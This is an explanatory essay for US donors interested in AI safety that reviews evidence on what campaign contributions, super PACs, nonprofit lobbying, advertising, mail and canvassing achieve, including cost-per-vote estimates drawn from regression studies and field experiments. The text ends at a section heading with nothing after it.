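# What political money buys: evidence on campaign spending and lobbying for AI safety donors

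## The donor's choice and how to measure a return

A donor in the United States has $3,500 to give and wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, which range from people misusing AI systems to developers losing control of them. How companies handle these risks depends partly on what lawmakers require, so the donor considers political giving as well as charity. Private money enters American politics mainly through election campaigns, which donors fund to change who holds office, and lobbying (direct communication with officials or their staff), which they fund to change what officeholders do.

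Political scientists long doubted that either route had much effect. *Campaign Finance*, a review by Weschle, describes decades of studies that found small effects of campaign money or none at all. Most voters assumed the opposite. In a 2015 New York Times poll, 85 percent said that legislators at least sometimes promote policies that directly help their donors. Newer studies, with better data and more careful designs, have moved the research closer to the public's view. But a donor with $3,500 needs to know what an extra $3,500 would achieve with each possible recipient, and evidence that money matters in general is not much help with that.

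### Four places to send it

The donor's first option is to give directly to a candidate's campaign. These donations are called hard money, and federal law caps them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) puts the cap at $3,500 per candidate per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle that ended on November 3, 2026, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The FEC adjusts the cap for inflation in odd-numbered years.

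A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces this arrangement to two court rulings in 2010. The ban on coordination has a legal purpose, but it also has a practical drawback. In an earlier case, *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court reasoned that spending is worth less to a candidate when it isn't arranged with them. For example, a super PAC can run an ad that the campaign would never have chosen.

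There are also two kinds of nonprofit, both named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, which must stay out of elections altogether and may lobby only a little. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a charity that opts for a numerical test may spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying tax-free, then 15, 10 and 5 percent of successive slices, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $2 million budget could therefore spend $250,000. Most charities never opt in and are held to a vaguer rule, that lobbying may be "no substantial part" of what they do. The tax code's definition of lobbying excludes nonpartisan research and contact with government agencies about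 anything other than legislation, so a charity can do a fair amount of policy work without using up its allowance.

Gifts to the super PAC or to either nonprofit have no cap comparable to the one on hard money. Donors can deduct only gifts to the charity. The IRS, the federal tax agency, states in *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* that gifts to such groups are generally not deductible as charitable contributions, and gifts to candidates and super PACs are not deductible either. The same $3,500 can therefore have a lower after-tax price (the spendable income the donor gives up) when it goes to a charity.

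### From dollars to a changed election

Most individual donors think they are affecting elections. In a survey by the political scientist Michael Barber that Weschle cites, 90 percent called this an extremely or somewhat important reason for giving. Most gifts are too small to affect a race noticeably. That doesn't make them worthless, since a tiny change in the chance of something very valuable can still be worth having, but it does mean that the donor has to multiply rather than go by feel. The sum looks like this:

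*Change in the chance of winning = (dollars ÷ cost per vote) × chance that one more vote decides the race*

*Value of the gift = change in the chance of winning × value of the win*

Cost per vote means the extra spending needed to improve the candidate's margin by one vote. Turning out a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home improves the margin by one, while persuading someone to switch from the opponent improves it by two.

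Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a donor thinks, based on polls and past results, that every margin from a 10,000-vote loss to a 10,000-vote win is equally likely. An extra vote changes the winner at only one of these roughly 20,000 margins, so it has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of deciding the race. If a vote costs $350, a $3,500 gift buys ten votes and raises the chance of winning by 1 in 2,000. If the donor thinks a win would do as much good as $10 million given to the best available charity, the gift is worth $5,000. Given directly to that charity, the money would have been worth $3,500, before any tax deduction.

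The value of the win is the easiest part of the return to misjudge. It is how much more this candidate would do for the donor's goals than whoever would otherwise hold the seat. If the opponent would vote the same way on AI, the win is worth almost nothing to this donor, however impressive the candidate is.

The formula also holds only for small sums. In the example above, a $10 million gift would buy more than 28,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 143 percentage points, which is impossible. The formula fails because votes get more expensive as a campaign spends more, and extra votes stop mattering once a candidate is well ahead. Even for a small gift, the estimate is very uncertain because errors in the three guesses (cost per vote, chance of a decisive vote, value of the win) multiply. If each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true value of the gift could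 lie anywhere between $185 and $135,000.

Two of those guesses also tend to rise together. The chance of casting the decisive vote is highest in close races, which also attract money from other donors. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* analyzes campaign records and attributes most of the variation in how House candidates spend to how close the election is. A donor who looks only for the tightest contest will usually find one where votes already cost a lot. A better target, if one exists, is a close race that other donors have overlooked.

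### The same sum for lobbying

A gift to a group that lobbies works through a parallel chain. Dollars pay for access, meaning meetings with lawmakers and their staff. Access changes the chance that some provision passes, and the provision has a value:

*Value of the gift = access the dollars buy × change in the provision's chance of passing for each unit of access × value of the provision*

The middle term is much harder to estimate than it is for an election. Every election produces a vote count, and a forecaster can compare thousands of elections. A provision on safety testing for AI models, for example, comes up a handful of times, in a different form each time, and nobody publishes how close it came to passing. Passage may also be the wrong thing to count. Weschle relays the argument that influence often takes the form of a sentence or two added to a bill or struck from it in committee,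 which a study of final votes would miss.

The two chains also overlap. Legislators are more willing to meet people who have given to their campaigns, so a gift to a candidate may work partly through access. A donor who adds up both effects could count the last term twice, because the value of the candidate's win may already include their vote for the provision.

### Why "the bigger spender usually wins" settles nothing

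The election formula now depends on the cost per vote. A donor needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of gaining one more vote by adding money to what the campaign already has. Dividing a campaign's spending by its votes gives the average cost, which is a poor guide to the marginal cost. A campaign that spends $2 million and wins 100,000 votes has spent an average of $20 a vote, but most of those people would have voted for their party's nominee even if the campaign had spent nothing. The early dollars also probably achieved more than the later ones.

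Two studies offer some evidence on how quickly returns fall. *The price of a vote* (2017), a study of proportional elections, found that among candidates with more than a minimal budget, those who spent more won more votes but fewer votes per dollar. In *The Spending Game*, Erikson and Palfrey (1993) examined two decades of US House races and found that the logarithm of spending predicted votes better than raw spending did. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points. Going from $200,000 to $400,000 helps as much as going from $2 million to $4 million, so the next dollar helps a campaign with $200,000 about ten times as much as one with $2 million.

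The win rate is another unreliable shortcut for measuring a donor's return. From 2000 to 2020, between 88 and 97 percent of House winners had outspent their opponents, according to LSE's *The 2020 election was the most expensive in history* (2020). That figure could be about the same even if spending had no effect on who won.

The Conversation's *Money in elections doesn't mean what you think it does* points out that comparing the average winner with the average loser hides how many races have no real competition. In a safe seat, the incumbent raises plenty, the challenger raises almost nothing, and the result is predictable long before the election. The expected result drives the money, which researchers call reverse causation. Some donors care more about having a friend in office than about changing who holds it, so they give to whoever they expect to win. Weschle cites Alexander Fouirnaies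 and Andrew Hall, who measured this effect and found that after a party narrowly wins a seat, its share of the contributions there rises by 20 to 25 percentage points in the next cycle.

Strong candidates also attract money and votes separately. A well-liked former mayor will raise more than an unknown, and would do better at the polls even with the same budget. A study that cannot observe a candidate's quality will credit the money with votes the candidate would have won anyway, a problem called omitted variable bias. Levitt (1994), *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, reduces this bias by looking only at House races in which the same two people faced each other more than once. Comparing the first contest with the second removes the effect of anything about the pair or the district that stayed the same. The estimated effect of challengers' spending fell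 to about a tenth of what earlier studies had reported. Some bias can remain, because a challenger's chances may improve between elections and attract more money, but a drop that large suggests that much of the effect reported earlier came from things other than money.

The remaining problem is that rivals react to each other. Erikson and Palfrey explain that when a challenger's chances improve, the challenger raises and spends more, so the effect of challengers' money looks bigger than it is. The worried incumbent spends more too. A safe incumbent might spend $300,000 and get 70 percent of the vote, while a threatened one spends $2 million and gets 52 percent. Across many such incumbents, spending will seem to lose votes. The political scientist Gary Jacobson's pioneering regressions, from 1978 on, showed a similar pattern, with a clear benefit for challengers and an effect for incumbents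 that was close to zero or even negative.

The biases run in different directions, so the raw correlation may be too high for one candidate in a race and too low for the other. A donor therefore can't correct for them just by marking the correlation down. The only remedy is to find spending that varied for reasons unrelated to the candidates' prospects.

### How researchers isolate cause

The cleanest way is to create that variation. In a field experiment, researchers take real voters, places or legislators and randomly choose which ones receive a mailer or an ad. With enough people in each group, the two groups are alike in everything except the mailer or ad, so a difference in how they vote must come from that or from chance, which statisticians can quantify. Campaigns have occasionally agreed to this on a large scale. Weschle describes a study in which Alan Gerber and colleagues worked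 with a campaign for governor to allocate about $2 million of advertising experimentally.

A field experiment gives a cost per vote almost directly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mailer costs $1 and raises turnout among a candidate's supporters by 0.2 percentage points. It then takes 500 mailers, or $500, to gain a vote. Effects this small are very hard to detect. When about half of the people in each group vote anyway, researchers need roughly half a million people per group for an effect of 0.2 points to be two standard errors from zero, unless they can use past voting records to predict who will turn out. A smaller experiment that finds "no effect" may show only that a vote costs more than about $100, which doesn't mean the money was wasted.

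Nobody can randomize an entire campaign's budget, so for larger questions researchers use natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the candidates' chances changes how much is spent. For example, presidential campaigns advertise in battleground states, but some media markets cross a state line, so people on the other side see the ads even though no campaign was seeking their votes. Researchers compare these people with others in their own state who live outside the market. Another natural experiment came in 2010, when the *Citizens United* ruling struck down bans on independent corporate spending in the states that had them and changed nothing in the states that did not. If elections in both groups of states would otherwise have moved in parallel, a gap that opens after the ruling is the effect of the new money. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which no one can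 fully check.

A regression discontinuity design exploits a sharp cutoff in a rule. Weschle gives an example from Brazil, where researchers used a jump in the spending limit for mayoral candidates. Towns just on either side of the cutoff should be nearly identical apart from the limit, so a difference in who wins suggests that money affected the result. Fouirnaies and Hall used a similar approach, with 50 percent of the vote as the cutoff, to show that winning a seat brings a party more contributions. A party that barely won and one that barely lost had about the same appeal, but only one held the seat afterward. The comparison is trustworthy because it stays so close to the cutoff, which also means it provides little evidence about places far from it.

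## Studies of total campaign spending in general elections

The political scientists who first studied spending in congressional elections ran regressions on newly available federal records of campaign spending, with no cutoff or court ruling to exploit. In *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition*, Milyo traces essentially all later work to a single equation, in which an incumbent's share of the vote depends on the logarithms of the incumbent's and the challenger's spending, plus some control variables. Later studies differ mainly in how they deal with what that equation leaves out.

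### Repairing the equation

Jacobson's 1978 regressions controlled for factors such as past election results. This adjusts for a district's partisan lean, so the votes a Democrat would win anyway in a Democratic city aren't attributed to spending. It doesn't adjust for the candidates' personal appeal or for incumbents' tendency to spend more when they are worried about losing. Jacobson found that challengers' spending wins votes but incumbents' spending does not. Taken literally, this would mean that incumbents gain nothing from the hours they spend fundraising.

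Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno disputed this in 1988. They added a measure of the challenger's quality and used instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is something that affects how much a candidate spends but has no other connection to the vote. Researchers use only the part of spending that the instrument predicts, because the rest may be a reaction to how the race is going. According to *Votes or Money?* (Bombardini and Trebbi 2007), Green and Krasno found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars raised a challenger's share of the vote by 2.4 percentage points and an incumbent's by 2.2, which suggests that incumbents had good reason to spend.

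An instrument for campaign spending is valid only if it affects votes through spending alone. In 1998 Alan Gerber tested earlier researchers' instruments and rejected them. For Senate elections he proposed using the candidates' personal wealth, since a rich candidate can keep spending whatever the polls show, and the amount spent in the race for the same state's other Senate seat. He found that spending by incumbents and challengers had equally large effects on votes, and the effect was statistically significant. But his design doesn't control for state characteristics that affect both spending and votes. Milyo gives media prices and party organization as examples.

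Levitt compared races between the same two opponents, which removes the influence of fixed traits of the candidates and the district. He found effects too small to distinguish statistically from zero, and he could not show that a dollar spent by a challenger did more than one spent by an incumbent. Weschle lists the study among those that confirmed Jacobson, even though Levitt concluded that spending has an extremely small impact whoever does it. Rematches are unusual, and a challenger who lost badly seldom gets a second nomination, so the sample may not represent House races in general. Milyo reran the analysis in 1998 with more years of data and a correction for this selection, and the conclusion held, though changes in a challenger's prospects between elections remain a problem.

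Thomas Stratmann took a related approach in 2009, comparing each House district with itself over time. This removes stable differences between districts but not differences between the candidates who run there. He also adjusted for the price of advertising, since $100,000 buys much more airtime in some districts than in others. His estimates were again small and similar for challengers and incumbents.

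Milyo treats Gerber, Levitt and Stratmann as the best of this literature and points out that nobody had combined their methods. He adds that even the combined methods would not account for campaign effort, which researchers can't observe. An incumbent who gets extra money may work less hard, and the lost effort could offset the votes the money gained. Milyo's own 2001 study could be an example. House incumbents in the study spent significantly more because they had gained power on a committee or because campaign finance law had changed, but they did no better at the polls.

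### What a vote costs in 2026 dollars

Bombardini and Trebbi converted Levitt's estimates into a cost per vote. In the specification they use, an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars raised a challenger's vote share by about 0.3 percentage points and an incumbent's by about 0.1. They put turnout in a typical House district at 256,500, so the challenger gained about 770 votes, at $130 each. The same calculation gives $390 per vote for an incumbent.

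These prices are per additional vote, in 1990 dollars. If turnout stays the same, 770 more votes for the challenger mean 770 fewer for the incumbent, so the margin moves by 1,540. The price of moving the margin by one vote is therefore half as much, or $65 for a challenger and $195 for an incumbent. Consumer prices have risen by a factor of roughly 2.5 since 1990, so these prices are about $160 and $490 in 2026 dollars.

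Bombardini and Trebbi also estimate the price of a vote themselves, inferring it from how industries give rather than measuring whether spending won votes. They assume that an industry can help a member of Congress with money or with its workers' votes. They matched contributions from 86 industries to local employment in each district and found that giving rises with the number of workers up to a point and then falls. The largest employer was the largest contributor in fewer than 2 percent of districts. Their model treats the fall as a substitution of votes for dollars, and the rate of exchange between the two gives the price of a vote. The published version of the paper, *Votes or money?* (Bombardini and Trebbi 2011), puts the average price at $145. In their model, a vote bought with advertising adds one to the incumbent's margin, so this figure doesn't need to be halved. The 2007 version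 estimates the price from the 2000 election. If the $145 is also in 2000 dollars, multiplying by about 1.9 gives $275 in 2026 dollars.

This is the price that incumbents seem willing to pay for a vote, and they could be wrong about what they are getting. The estimate is also shaky. In the 2007 version, the average was $339 a vote and the median was $100, excluding the third of districts where the estimate hit the model's limits of $0 or $1,000.

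The biggest problem with updating for inflation is that it assumes campaigns still spend what they spent in 1990. If votes rise with the logarithm of spending, the cost of the next vote rises in proportion to the budget. Milyo applies the three best estimates to the 76 closest House races of 2012, where challengers spent just over $1.7 million on average and outside groups spent another $2.2 million on their behalf. At that level, an extra $100,000 adds 0.147 percentage points to the challenger's vote share using Gerber's estimate, 0.078 using Stratmann's and 0.019 using Levitt's. With 200,000 voters, the turnout Milyo assumes for the Gerber estimate, those are gains of 294, 156 and 38 votes. Dividing $100,000 by each gain, halving the result and adding about 45 percent for inflation since 2012 gives the last three rows below.

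| Estimate | Cost of one more vote for the candidate | Cost of improving the margin by one | The same in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Krasno, challenger | $16 (1990) | $8 | $20 |
| Levitt, challenger | $130 (1990) | $65 | $160 |
| Levitt, incumbent | $390 (1990) | $195 | $490 |
| Bombardini and Trebbi, incumbent | $145 (2000) | $145 | $275 |
| Gerber, challenger at 2012 spending | $340 (2012) | $170 | $250 |
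| Stratmann, challenger at 2012 spending | $640 (2012) | $320 | $460 |
| Levitt, challenger at 2012 spending | $2,630 (2012) | $1,315 | $1,900 |

The table lists Levitt's study at both $160 and $1,900 for the same kind of candidate. The higher figure is more relevant to a donor considering a close House race because it accounts for the money already in the race. Milyo acknowledges that it may be too high if campaigns have become better at using money since the 1980s. It also treats a dollar from an outside group as equal to a dollar from the candidate, an assumption Milyo makes only as a first pass. Because Levitt's estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the data set no upper limit on the cost.

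Milyo describes the three studies as giving similar answers, and all of them imply that a $5,000 contribution adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point in a close House race, so a single check is unlikely to swing one. But the difference between one thousandth of a point and seven thousandths matters to a donor who is multiplying small chances by large stakes. A $3,500 contribution would improve the margin by about 14 votes on Gerber's estimate and by fewer than two on Levitt's.

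### When the rules change

Newer studies mostly drop the equation and look at what happened when a law let more money in or kept it out. The best known concern *Citizens United*. According to Weschle's summary of three of them, independent corporate spending rose sharply in states where the ruling struck down a ban on it, especially spending for Republicans, whose chance of winning a seat rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, put the gain in state house races at about 4 points overall and at 10 or more in several states. *After Citizens United* (2020), which also covers the companion ruling that allowed super PACs, found strong evidence of Republican gains too.

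Republicans benefited because corporations and business-minded donors lean Republican. These results don't suggest that a dollar works better for one party than for the other. The new money was independent spending, which is more useful to know for a donor choosing between hard money and a super PAC. The older regressions covered only spending by the candidates' campaigns, so they could not show whether outside groups' money works. The *Citizens United* studies suggest that it does, at least in state legislative races.

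Andrew Hall studied state bans on corporate contributions to candidates between 1990 and 2012. According to Weschle, Hall found that the bans raised the Democrats' share of all donations, and that each extra percentage point of the money raised a party's share of the seats by half a percentage point. Suppose each party's candidates for a 100-seat chamber raise $25 million. Another $1 million for one party would lift its share of the money from 50 to about 51 percent and, by Hall's ratio, win it half a seat. At that rate of $2 million a seat, a $3,500 gift would buy about 1/570 of a seat. That is a respectable return if the seat matters to the donor, but it assumes that the donor's money would have the same effect as the corporate money in Hall's data.

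An earlier ruling allows a similar test. *Buckley v. Valeo* struck down limits on candidates' spending in state elections, which 26 states had in 1976. Harvey (2019), in *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?*, compared these states with the rest. Between 1974 and 1976, the average Republican share of the vote for state legislatures rose by almost 5 points where the limits fell and stayed flat elsewhere. In races for governor, it rose by almost 4 points. Republicans had a very bad year in 1974, the year of Watergate, and may have recovered faster in some states than in others for other reasons. Harvey's results generally hold when 1978 replaces 1976 as the first election after the ruling, and when the southern states are left out.

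As a check, Harvey also looked at US House elections, which *Buckley* did not directly affect because the federal spending limits it struck down had never taken effect. Republican House candidates gained in the affected states only where state elections were on the same ballot, as one would expect if better-funded state campaigns were bringing out Republican voters.

Studies from other countries, most of them cited here from Weschle's review, found similar effects. When Britain allowed higher spending, campaigns became more expensive and Conservative candidates won a larger share of the vote. In French municipal elections, tighter spending limits helped challengers. In Brazilian towns with higher limits, fewer people ran for mayor, candidates spent more, and incumbents and major-party candidates won more often. The winners were also more likely to be wealthy and male.

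### How small effects add up to visible ones

Weschle concludes from studies like these that the old consensus, that campaign spending has little impact, is "no longer tenable." Yet the best regressions still imply that a vote in a close House race costs hundreds of dollars or more. Weschle reconciles such findings for incumbents and challengers by separating the effect of the next dollar from the effect of total spending. This distinction is correct but limited, and we can check whether the numbers fit it.

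A small shift in votes could raise the chance of winning by 4 points. Minozzi, Madson and Siegel (2024) note in *Can money buy control of Congress?* that margins of less than 9 points decided about 24 percent of US House seats in 2018. If state house seats are about as competitive, and the close ones are split evenly between the parties with margins spread evenly from 0 to 9 points, a 9-point swing in the margin would flip 12 percent of seats to the party it favored. Flipping 3 or 4 percent would take a swing of 2 to 3 points, or between 1.1 and 1.5 points of vote share.

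Milyo's figures imply that doubling a candidate's budget adds about 4 points of vote share on Gerber's estimate, 2 on Stratmann's and half a point on Levitt's. On the logarithmic curves, one side would need to spend 20 to 30 percent more to gain those 1.1 to 1.5 points if Gerber is right, 45 to 60 percent more if Stratmann is, and four to seven times as much if Levitt is. The results from *Citizens United* are therefore quite compatible with Gerber's and Stratmann's estimates but hard to reconcile with Levitt's, which is probably too low. A donor might reasonably give more weight to the rows of the table near $250 and $460 than to the one at $1,900.

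Some of the gap may come from money's effect on who runs, which a regression on a fixed pair of candidates cannot detect. After *Buckley*, Republicans contested more legislative seats in the affected states and Democrats contested fewer. According to Harvey, Klumpp and colleagues found a similar pattern after *Citizens United*, with more Republican incumbents running again and fewer Democrats entering races. Harvey points out that money can change an election without being spent, because potential opponents who know it is available may stay out. A change in the law can have this effect across a whole state because every potential candidate hears about it, but a late gift to a candidate who already has an opponent comes too late to keep that opponent out.

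Diminishing returns explain much of the rest. Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020), in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, studied parliamentary elections in France and Britain from 1993 to 2017, where the law keeps budgets tiny by American standards. A French candidate in a constituency of 100,000 people may spend about €53,000, and neither country allows television advertising by candidates. To isolate the effect of spending, the study used a French ban on corporate donations that first applied in the surprise election of 1997. Within the same party, candidates who had depended on such donations lost more money than those who hadn't, and also lost votes. Across parties and years, a vote cost between €2 and €93, with candidates of extreme parties paying up to ten times as much as others. Even the top of that range is well below most of the American estimates. Bekkouche and colleagues suggest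 that high American spending helps explain why researchers such as Levitt found so little effect. VoxEU's *How money can turn electoral results upside down* makes the same point with the question of what one more dollar of television advertising is worth after the first million.

Diminishing returns also explain Jacobson's original puzzle. Challengers usually have less money than incumbents, so an extra dollar helps them more, even if both would get the same result from the same budget. In *Money in Politics*, Le, Onur and colleagues (2024) studied House elections from 2000 to 2018, using the chance of winning instead of vote share, as Milyo had urged. More spending went with a higher chance of winning for both challengers and incumbents, but incumbents got less for their money, which Le and colleagues attribute to diminishing returns.

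Minozzi and colleagues found that the balance between the two sides matters too. They analyzed congressional elections from 1980 to 2018 with a machine-learning method that does not assume the effect of money is linear. An additional dollar was associated with the largest change in votes when the two sides were spending about the same amount, and with little change when one side was far ahead. In the House, moving from a $1.7 million Republican advantage to an equally large Democratic one was associated with a 9-point rise in the Democratic share of the vote. That is more than the older regressions would predict, and it probably overstates the effect of money. Minozzi and colleagues say they are not identifying a causal effect, so omitted variable bias may remain. They also assume that the other party does not respond, but one side's gift may prompt a donor on the other side to match it.

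The trend in these results over time is more informative for a donor in 2026. The association between money and seats has weakened over four decades, and in the last decade the possibility of buying control of Congress seems to have faded. Total spending per seat has more than doubled, and the gap between the two sides has widened, so fewer races are near parity. Minozzi and colleagues add that voters increasingly treat congressional races as contests between national parties. That leaves fewer people for a campaign to persuade or turn out, and in a saturated race those people have already seen the ads many times.

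According to AdImpact's *2024 House Spending Analysis* (2024), 17 House seats changed party in 2024, and 13 of them had more than $10 million in advertising. New York's 19th district set the record, with $47.2 million in the general election alone. If the two sides split that evenly, each had more than four times as much, adjusted for inflation, as the average challenger in the close 2012 races Milyo studied. If votes rise with the logarithm of spending, an additional dollar in New York's 19th would have bought less than a quarter as many votes as it did for that average challenger.

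## Experiments on advertising, mail and canvassing

A regression on total spending treats a dollar for office rent the same as a dollar for television. A field experiment can measure the effect of one kind of purchase, such as a mailer or a television ad. But few campaigns will leave some voters uncontacted for the sake of research, so the experiments cover a small and unusual set of contests.

### Mail from incumbents and from a challenger

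Between 1999 and 2002, Alan Gerber worked with candidates in Connecticut and New Jersey who let him choose at random which households or voting wards got campaign mail. J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomized trials, covers five of these experiments, which included 164,220 households. Mail from incumbents had no measurable effect in three general elections, for the New Jersey Assembly, the Connecticut House and Congress. In a Connecticut mayoral race, mail attacking the incumbent improved the challenger's margin by one vote for every 12 households that received it.

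If the mail cost $3 a household, which is only a guess, the challenger paid $36 a vote, far less than the regression estimates for a close House race. But the mail's estimated effect is very uncertain. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) restates it as a gain of 4.2 percentage points of vote share, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 9.1. The effect on the margin is twice as large, so the interval runs from a loss of one vote per 70 households to a gain of one per 5 or 6.

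The evidence for a difference between challengers and incumbents is even weaker. The experiments in the two state legislative races were small, and their intervals are wide enough to include the challenger's 4.2 points. Only the experiment in the congressional general election, with more than 93,000 households, was precise. It found an effect of 0.01 points, and at most about half a point. So the comparison is really between one challenger for mayor and one safe member of Congress. The fifth experiment also tested a congressional incumbent's mail, but in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. That mail raised the margin by 2.7 points in the wards that received it.

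In *Does campaign spending work?*, Gerber attributes the weak results for incumbents to their motives. Incumbents who want to win, but don't care much about the margin, keep spending as insurance against an unexpectedly close race. The race usually stays safe, and the extra money barely changes the vote. Donors who give to safe incumbents are paying for the same insurance.

### A governor's ads in Texas

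In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers decide where and when his re-election ads would start. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, call this the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. It covered about $2 million of television and radio time. In 18 of the state's 20 media markets (areas that receive the same local stations), the researchers randomly chose the week the ads began and how often the television ads ran. Interviewers polled voters before, during and after the three-week campaign.

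According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher on average in weeks when the television ads aired, and 6 points higher at the heaviest volume of advertising. One week later the effect was −0.17 points, essentially zero. The radio ads had no significant effect at any point.

J-PAL also works out what the votes would cost. Advertising at the heaviest volume across Texas costs about $3 million a week, and a shift of 5 points among 14 million voters is 700,000 votes:

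*$3,000,000 ÷ (0.05 × 14,000,000) = $4.29 per vote*

That is about $7 in 2026 dollars, compared with the $250 to $460 that the more credible regressions imply for a close House race. But Perry made this gain in January, and it had vanished before the primary in March, let alone the general election in November.

### Forty-nine experiments on persuasion

One experiment in one state could be a fluke. Kalla and Broockman collected every public study they could find that credibly measured how campaign contact or advertising changed Americans' choice of candidate. They then averaged the results in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. They found 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. The table gives their averages for the existing studies, in percentage points of vote share.

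| Election and timing | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

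The top row covers mail, phone calls, visits, television and online ads. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the effect in a general election is zero. The result is the same in competitive and uncompetitive races and at every level of government.

The existing studies of personal contact were imprecise, so the nine new ones all tested door-to-door canvassing. They were run with Working America, which sends paid canvassers to talk with voters about the economy. It recruited voters into what looked like an ordinary online survey, then visited them. Canvassers gave a randomly chosen group a pitch for a candidate and talked with the others about something else. Only people who answered the door were compared, so differences between those who were home and those who weren't could not affect the result. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, four such experiments in Ohio,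 North Carolina, Florida and Missouri found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Combining the new and old studies gives an estimated effect of 0.58 points for late personal contact, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Kalla and Broockman attribute this failure to party labels and familiarity. By the last weeks of a general election, voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have learned as much about the candidates as they want to, so a flyer that repeats this information gives few people a reason to cross party lines. Poor canvassing can't explain the failure, because the same organization had moved support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, and some of that gain seemed to last into the final week. Voters also hadn't heard too many pitches at the door, since most had no other visit of this kind.

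Earlier contact often changes minds, but the effect doesn't last. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points. When the researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day, the gain had disappeared, and canvassing them at that stage produced no new gain. Mail in state legislative races followed the same pattern, with a gain of 3 points at first and none later.

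The evidence on primaries is weaker than Kalla and Broockman suggest. They describe clear and significant effects, but the confidence interval for the average effect includes zero. That average comes from seven estimates, which range from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 points for in-person visits by the candidate. The evidence on ballot measures is much stronger and comes from 23 estimates.

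An effect of 0.13 points is close to zero, but it still means one extra vote for every 800 people the campaign contacts. At $1 a mailer, the illustrative price used earlier, that is $800 a vote, or $400 per vote of margin if the new supporter would otherwise have backed the opponent. This is close to Stratmann's $460 for a House challenger. At the optimistic end of the interval, which Kalla and Broockman put at one vote in 175, the cost would be under $90 per vote of margin. At the pessimistic end, the mail would lose votes. A doorstep conversation costs far more than a mailer, so canvassing to persuade voters would be very poor value if its effect were this small.

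The experiments mostly measure the effect of one additional contact, and many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. Money can also help a candidate change position or win better press coverage, and the experiments don't measure the effects of either.

### Persuasion that lasts to election day

A few campaigns did change votes in the final two months, all after unusually thorough research. In 2008 a group that supports abortion rights surveyed voters in Oregon and sent mail only to those who agreed with it. Many of them hadn't realized that the state's Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The mail corrected this mistake and shifted their votes by about 4 points. This approach requires an incumbent who disagrees with the state's voters on an issue they care about, and it reaches only people who answer surveys.

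In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers about the cost of a law, signed by the governor, that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters became more likely to support the governor's Democratic challenger and white voters less likely. The organization had not expected this, and it took many white voters off its list after seeing the experiment's results. On the same visits, canvassers handed out a flyer for a nonpartisan state supreme court race, which seemed to work better than the one for governor. This is what we would expect if party labels are what block persuasion.

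The organization also used its first round of results to choose whom to visit in the rest of the campaign. In a brief for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition. That figure relies on stronger assumptions because it comes from comparing voters over time, not from a new random draw. They also warn that these late successes could be statistical flukes. But a donor choosing between two groups with similar plans has some reason to prefer the one that tests its targeting first.

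### Getting supporters to vote

Campaigns are better at getting people to the polls than at changing their minds. Enos and Fowler (2015) cite a meta-analysis by Donald Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow of more than 200 turnout experiments. On average, canvassing raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point, mail by 0.7 and phone calls by 0.4.

At those rates, it takes 100 visits, 143 mailings or 250 calls to produce one extra voter. At the same illustrative $1 per mailing, an extra voter costs $143 by mail. Visits would be cheaper than mail only if each cost less than about $1.40, and calls only if each cost less than about 57 cents. Real prices vary by place and by whether the callers and canvassers are volunteers, so a donor should ask a group for its own prices.

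An extra voter adds less than one vote to a candidate's margin on average, because campaigns can't tell exactly who supports them. If 80 percent of the people a group brings to the polls vote for its candidate, 100 extra voters improve the margin by 60 votes, so $143 per extra voter becomes about $240 per vote of margin. This is still less than the $400 for persuasion by mail at the same price, even though each successful persuasion moves the margin by two votes.

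The same holds for canvassing. In a separate experiment in North Carolina in 2016, Working America's visits raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman estimate that the canvassers would have produced fewer net votes by spending their time on persuasion, and suggest that campaigns may invest too little in turnout. But turnout efforts have smaller effects in competitive general elections, especially in presidential years, and a candidate can run out of supporters who need encouragement to vote.

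### Ads on either side of a media-market border

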